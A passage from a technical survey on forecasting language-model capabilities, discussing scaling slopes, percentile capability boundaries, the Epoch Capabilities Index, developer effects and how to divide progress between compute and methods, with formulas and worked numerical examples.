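Here $R_i$ measures the amount of reinforcement learning and $T_i$ is the log of the number of reasoning tokens per question. If we leave out $T_i$, and models ten times larger also reason ten times longer, the size slope becomes $\beta + \tau$. Users can often change how much a model reasons after its release, so a forecast should state the reasoning budget it assumes.

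Reasoning models have already made one type of forecast too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale using 38 benchmarks. A straight line fitted to the best models up to September 2024, a date the researchers chose as the worst case for the forecast, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. All the models that advanced the frontier after that date were reasoning models.

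They also found a break in the trend in April 2024, when progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The break came before the first reasoning models, so those can't be the whole explanation. The evidence for the break is modest, because the same method wrongly detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated data sets that had none.

### Capability boundaries over time

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether relationships estimated on older models hold for newer ones. (The lead researcher is not the Zhang of the train-before-test study.) Instead of an average, they estimated what a competent developer can achieve with a given amount of pretraining computation. Their "capability boundary" is the 98th percentile of scores among post-trained models whose base models used the same computation.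 It follows an S-shaped curve:

$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + bz)}}$$

where $z$ is the log of the computation, $y_0$ is the floor and $L$ is the height of the rise. The fitting method penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, so the curve settles where about 2 per cent of scores are above it.

A percentile is safer than the maximum because a few scores are implausible. One fine-tune of Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83 per cent on BBH, while the next best model with the same base scored 36.

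The team used both versions of the leaderboard and ran about 2,400 other open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, through the leaderboard's evaluation software. They divided the second leaderboard's models into four consecutive periods, fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next.

| Benchmark | Answer format | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Change between periods |
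|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Multiple choice | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | 56.3% | Stable |
| MuSR | Multiple choice | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | 42.4% | Stable |
| IFEval | Free text | 82.8% | Some upward movement |
| MATH Level 5 | Free text | 53.9% | Clear upward movement |

The newly evaluated models mostly stayed below the old boundaries. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, where the boundary rose mostly for models with a lot of pretraining compute.

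"Stable" means that the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. This standard is looser than it sounds, because at 96 per cent twice as many models as intended exceed the boundary. Across all six benchmarks, the curve missed its target by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores computation. The tests between periods covered only the amounts of computation used in both, so they don't show whether the curve works for larger training runs.

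Small shifts in the boundary between neighbouring periods can add up to a large change over several years. In a separate fit using model size and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro and from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH between the start and end of their data.

The four stable benchmarks are the four multiple-choice ones. The leaderboard scores these by comparing option probabilities, so the model can't reason in writing first. The stable boundaries are therefore useful for forecasting scores under this procedure, but they may exclude most of the gain from reasoning at run time.

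The study doesn't correct the scores for measurement error, which matters more for a high percentile than for an average. Suppose the true scores of models with the same computation have a standard deviation of 2 points on GPQA, and noise has a standard deviation of another 2. The combined standard deviation is 2.8, which puts the 98th percentile 5.8 points above the average instead of 4.1, so the boundary is 1.7 points too high. If the noise is similar in every period, it should have little effect on how much the boundary appears to move.

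When the researchers applied their method to principal components of the scores, only the first component clearly rose with compute. This agrees with the latent regression, in which the general factor has by far the steepest size slope. Among leading models with known or estimated compute, scores on GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of GPQA, rose with compute. Scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics competition did not, which suggests that differences in method matter more on those two tests.

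### Dividing past progress

To divide past progress, we can multiply the growth in log size by the slope and attribute the rest to better methods:

$$\Delta\theta = \beta\,\Delta x + \text{rest}$$

Suppose the best models improve by 2.0 units while growing thirtyfold. With a slope of 1.05, size accounts for 1.55 units of the improvement and method for 0.45, or 22 per cent. But if errors in the recorded sizes have shrunk the slope by a sixth, the true slope is 1.26 and method contributes only 0.14 units, or 7 per cent. A moderate error in the slope changes the estimated contribution of method by a factor of three.

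Ho and colleagues used training computation instead of parameter count. They first estimated each model's capability $C_m$ from its benchmark scores with a logistic curve, without using size or date. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then divided the progress using

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

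where $F_m$ is the model's training computation and $b_m$ is the quality of its methods, including its data and post-training. They estimated $k$ from three Llama families with four models each, since models in a family share a recipe. The average was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in computation adds 0.39 units.

Among frontier models, $b_m$ rose by about 0.30 units a year, roughly half of all progress. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. Estimates of this factor range from 1 to 50, and the corresponding gain without extra computation is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so better methods could account for between a fifth and nine-tenths of the progress.

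These results don't explicitly include the error in the capability estimates. The second step treats $C_m$ as exact, and the confidence intervals come from how much $b_m$ scatters around a straight line over time. Noise in the scores adds to that scatter, so the intervals include some of it indirectly, but they don't include its effect on $k$. The noise doesn't bias $k$ on average, but $k$ is very uncertain with only four models per family. The estimate of $k$ was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which changes the estimated yearly reduction in computation from a factor of 4 to a factor of 20.

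The research group Epoch AI maintains a version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Adding new results can slightly change the scores of old models, so it is safer to forecast a model's distance from a named model than its absolute score. Epoch AI also reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, benchmark scores overstate the capabilities of open models relative to closed ones.

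### Developer effects

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the sources of progress using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed the log-odds of each model's MMLU-Pro score on the log of its training compute, with separate effects for three release periods and for developers. The period effects represent methods that spread across the field, and the developer effects represent a company's own methods, or "secret sauce".

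A tenfold increase in computation raised the log-odds by 0.79. Shared progress between periods about 20 months apart had the same effect as 7.5 times more computation, or about 3.4 times more per year. This rate is well within the range of Ho and colleagues, whose estimate also includes companies' own methods. Computation explained 32 per cent of the differences among all 809 models. Developers explained 14 to 34 per cent, depending on which models the analysis included, and 32 to 47 per cent remained unexplained.

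At the frontier, computation contributed much more than shared progress. The computation used for the best model in the data grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, or 3.7 orders of magnitude, which adds $0.79 \times 3.7 = 2.9$ to the log-odds, compared with 0.7 from shared progress. Mertens and colleagues conclude that computation explains 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance.

That conclusion compares Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, and it depends on how much computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5, which the company has not disclosed. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which took about $8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so a factor of 5,000 implies about $4 \times 10^{27}$ for GPT-4.5. If the true number were ten times smaller, the contribution of computation would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the difference would move to GPT-4.5's model-specific effect. The study found that effect to be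 worse than Llama 2 70B's, with each measured relative to the same company's other models.

The study also counts only pretraining compute, and its best recent model is not a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 scores 2.28 on Ho and colleagues' scale, higher than the 2.09 for GPT-4.5, which came out later. Using o1 to measure the frontier would probably increase the share of progress attributed to methods.

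The regression has no term for measurement error, so noise in the scores becomes part of the unexplained "model-specific" differences. With these differences, models at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th, after allowing for developer and period. If prompt formatting and the choice of questions add noise of 2 points to a typical MMLU-Pro score, removing that noise would lower this ratio only to between 37 and 39. The noise matters more for weak models, whose scores are close to the guessing rate.

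Systematic errors are harder to rule out. Microsoft's developer effect was equivalent to 60 times more computation than small developers use, and DeepSeek's to 2.3 times. The regression doesn't show whether such an effect comes from better methods or from practice on similar questions.

### When methods depend on scale

All these divisions assume that the contributions of scale and method add up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence against this. For 2017 to 2023, it attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains (on a log scale) to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and Chinchilla's new balance between model size and training text.

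If a new method adds one unit of capability to a large model and none to a small one, that unit requires both the method and the scale, and we could credit it to either. So a forecast that adds a fixed yearly gain from better methods will be too high if computation stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once a model has too little computation to use them. But it also notes that researchers may have developed methods for large models because computation was growing. If that growth slowed, they might find more methods that help at a fixed size.
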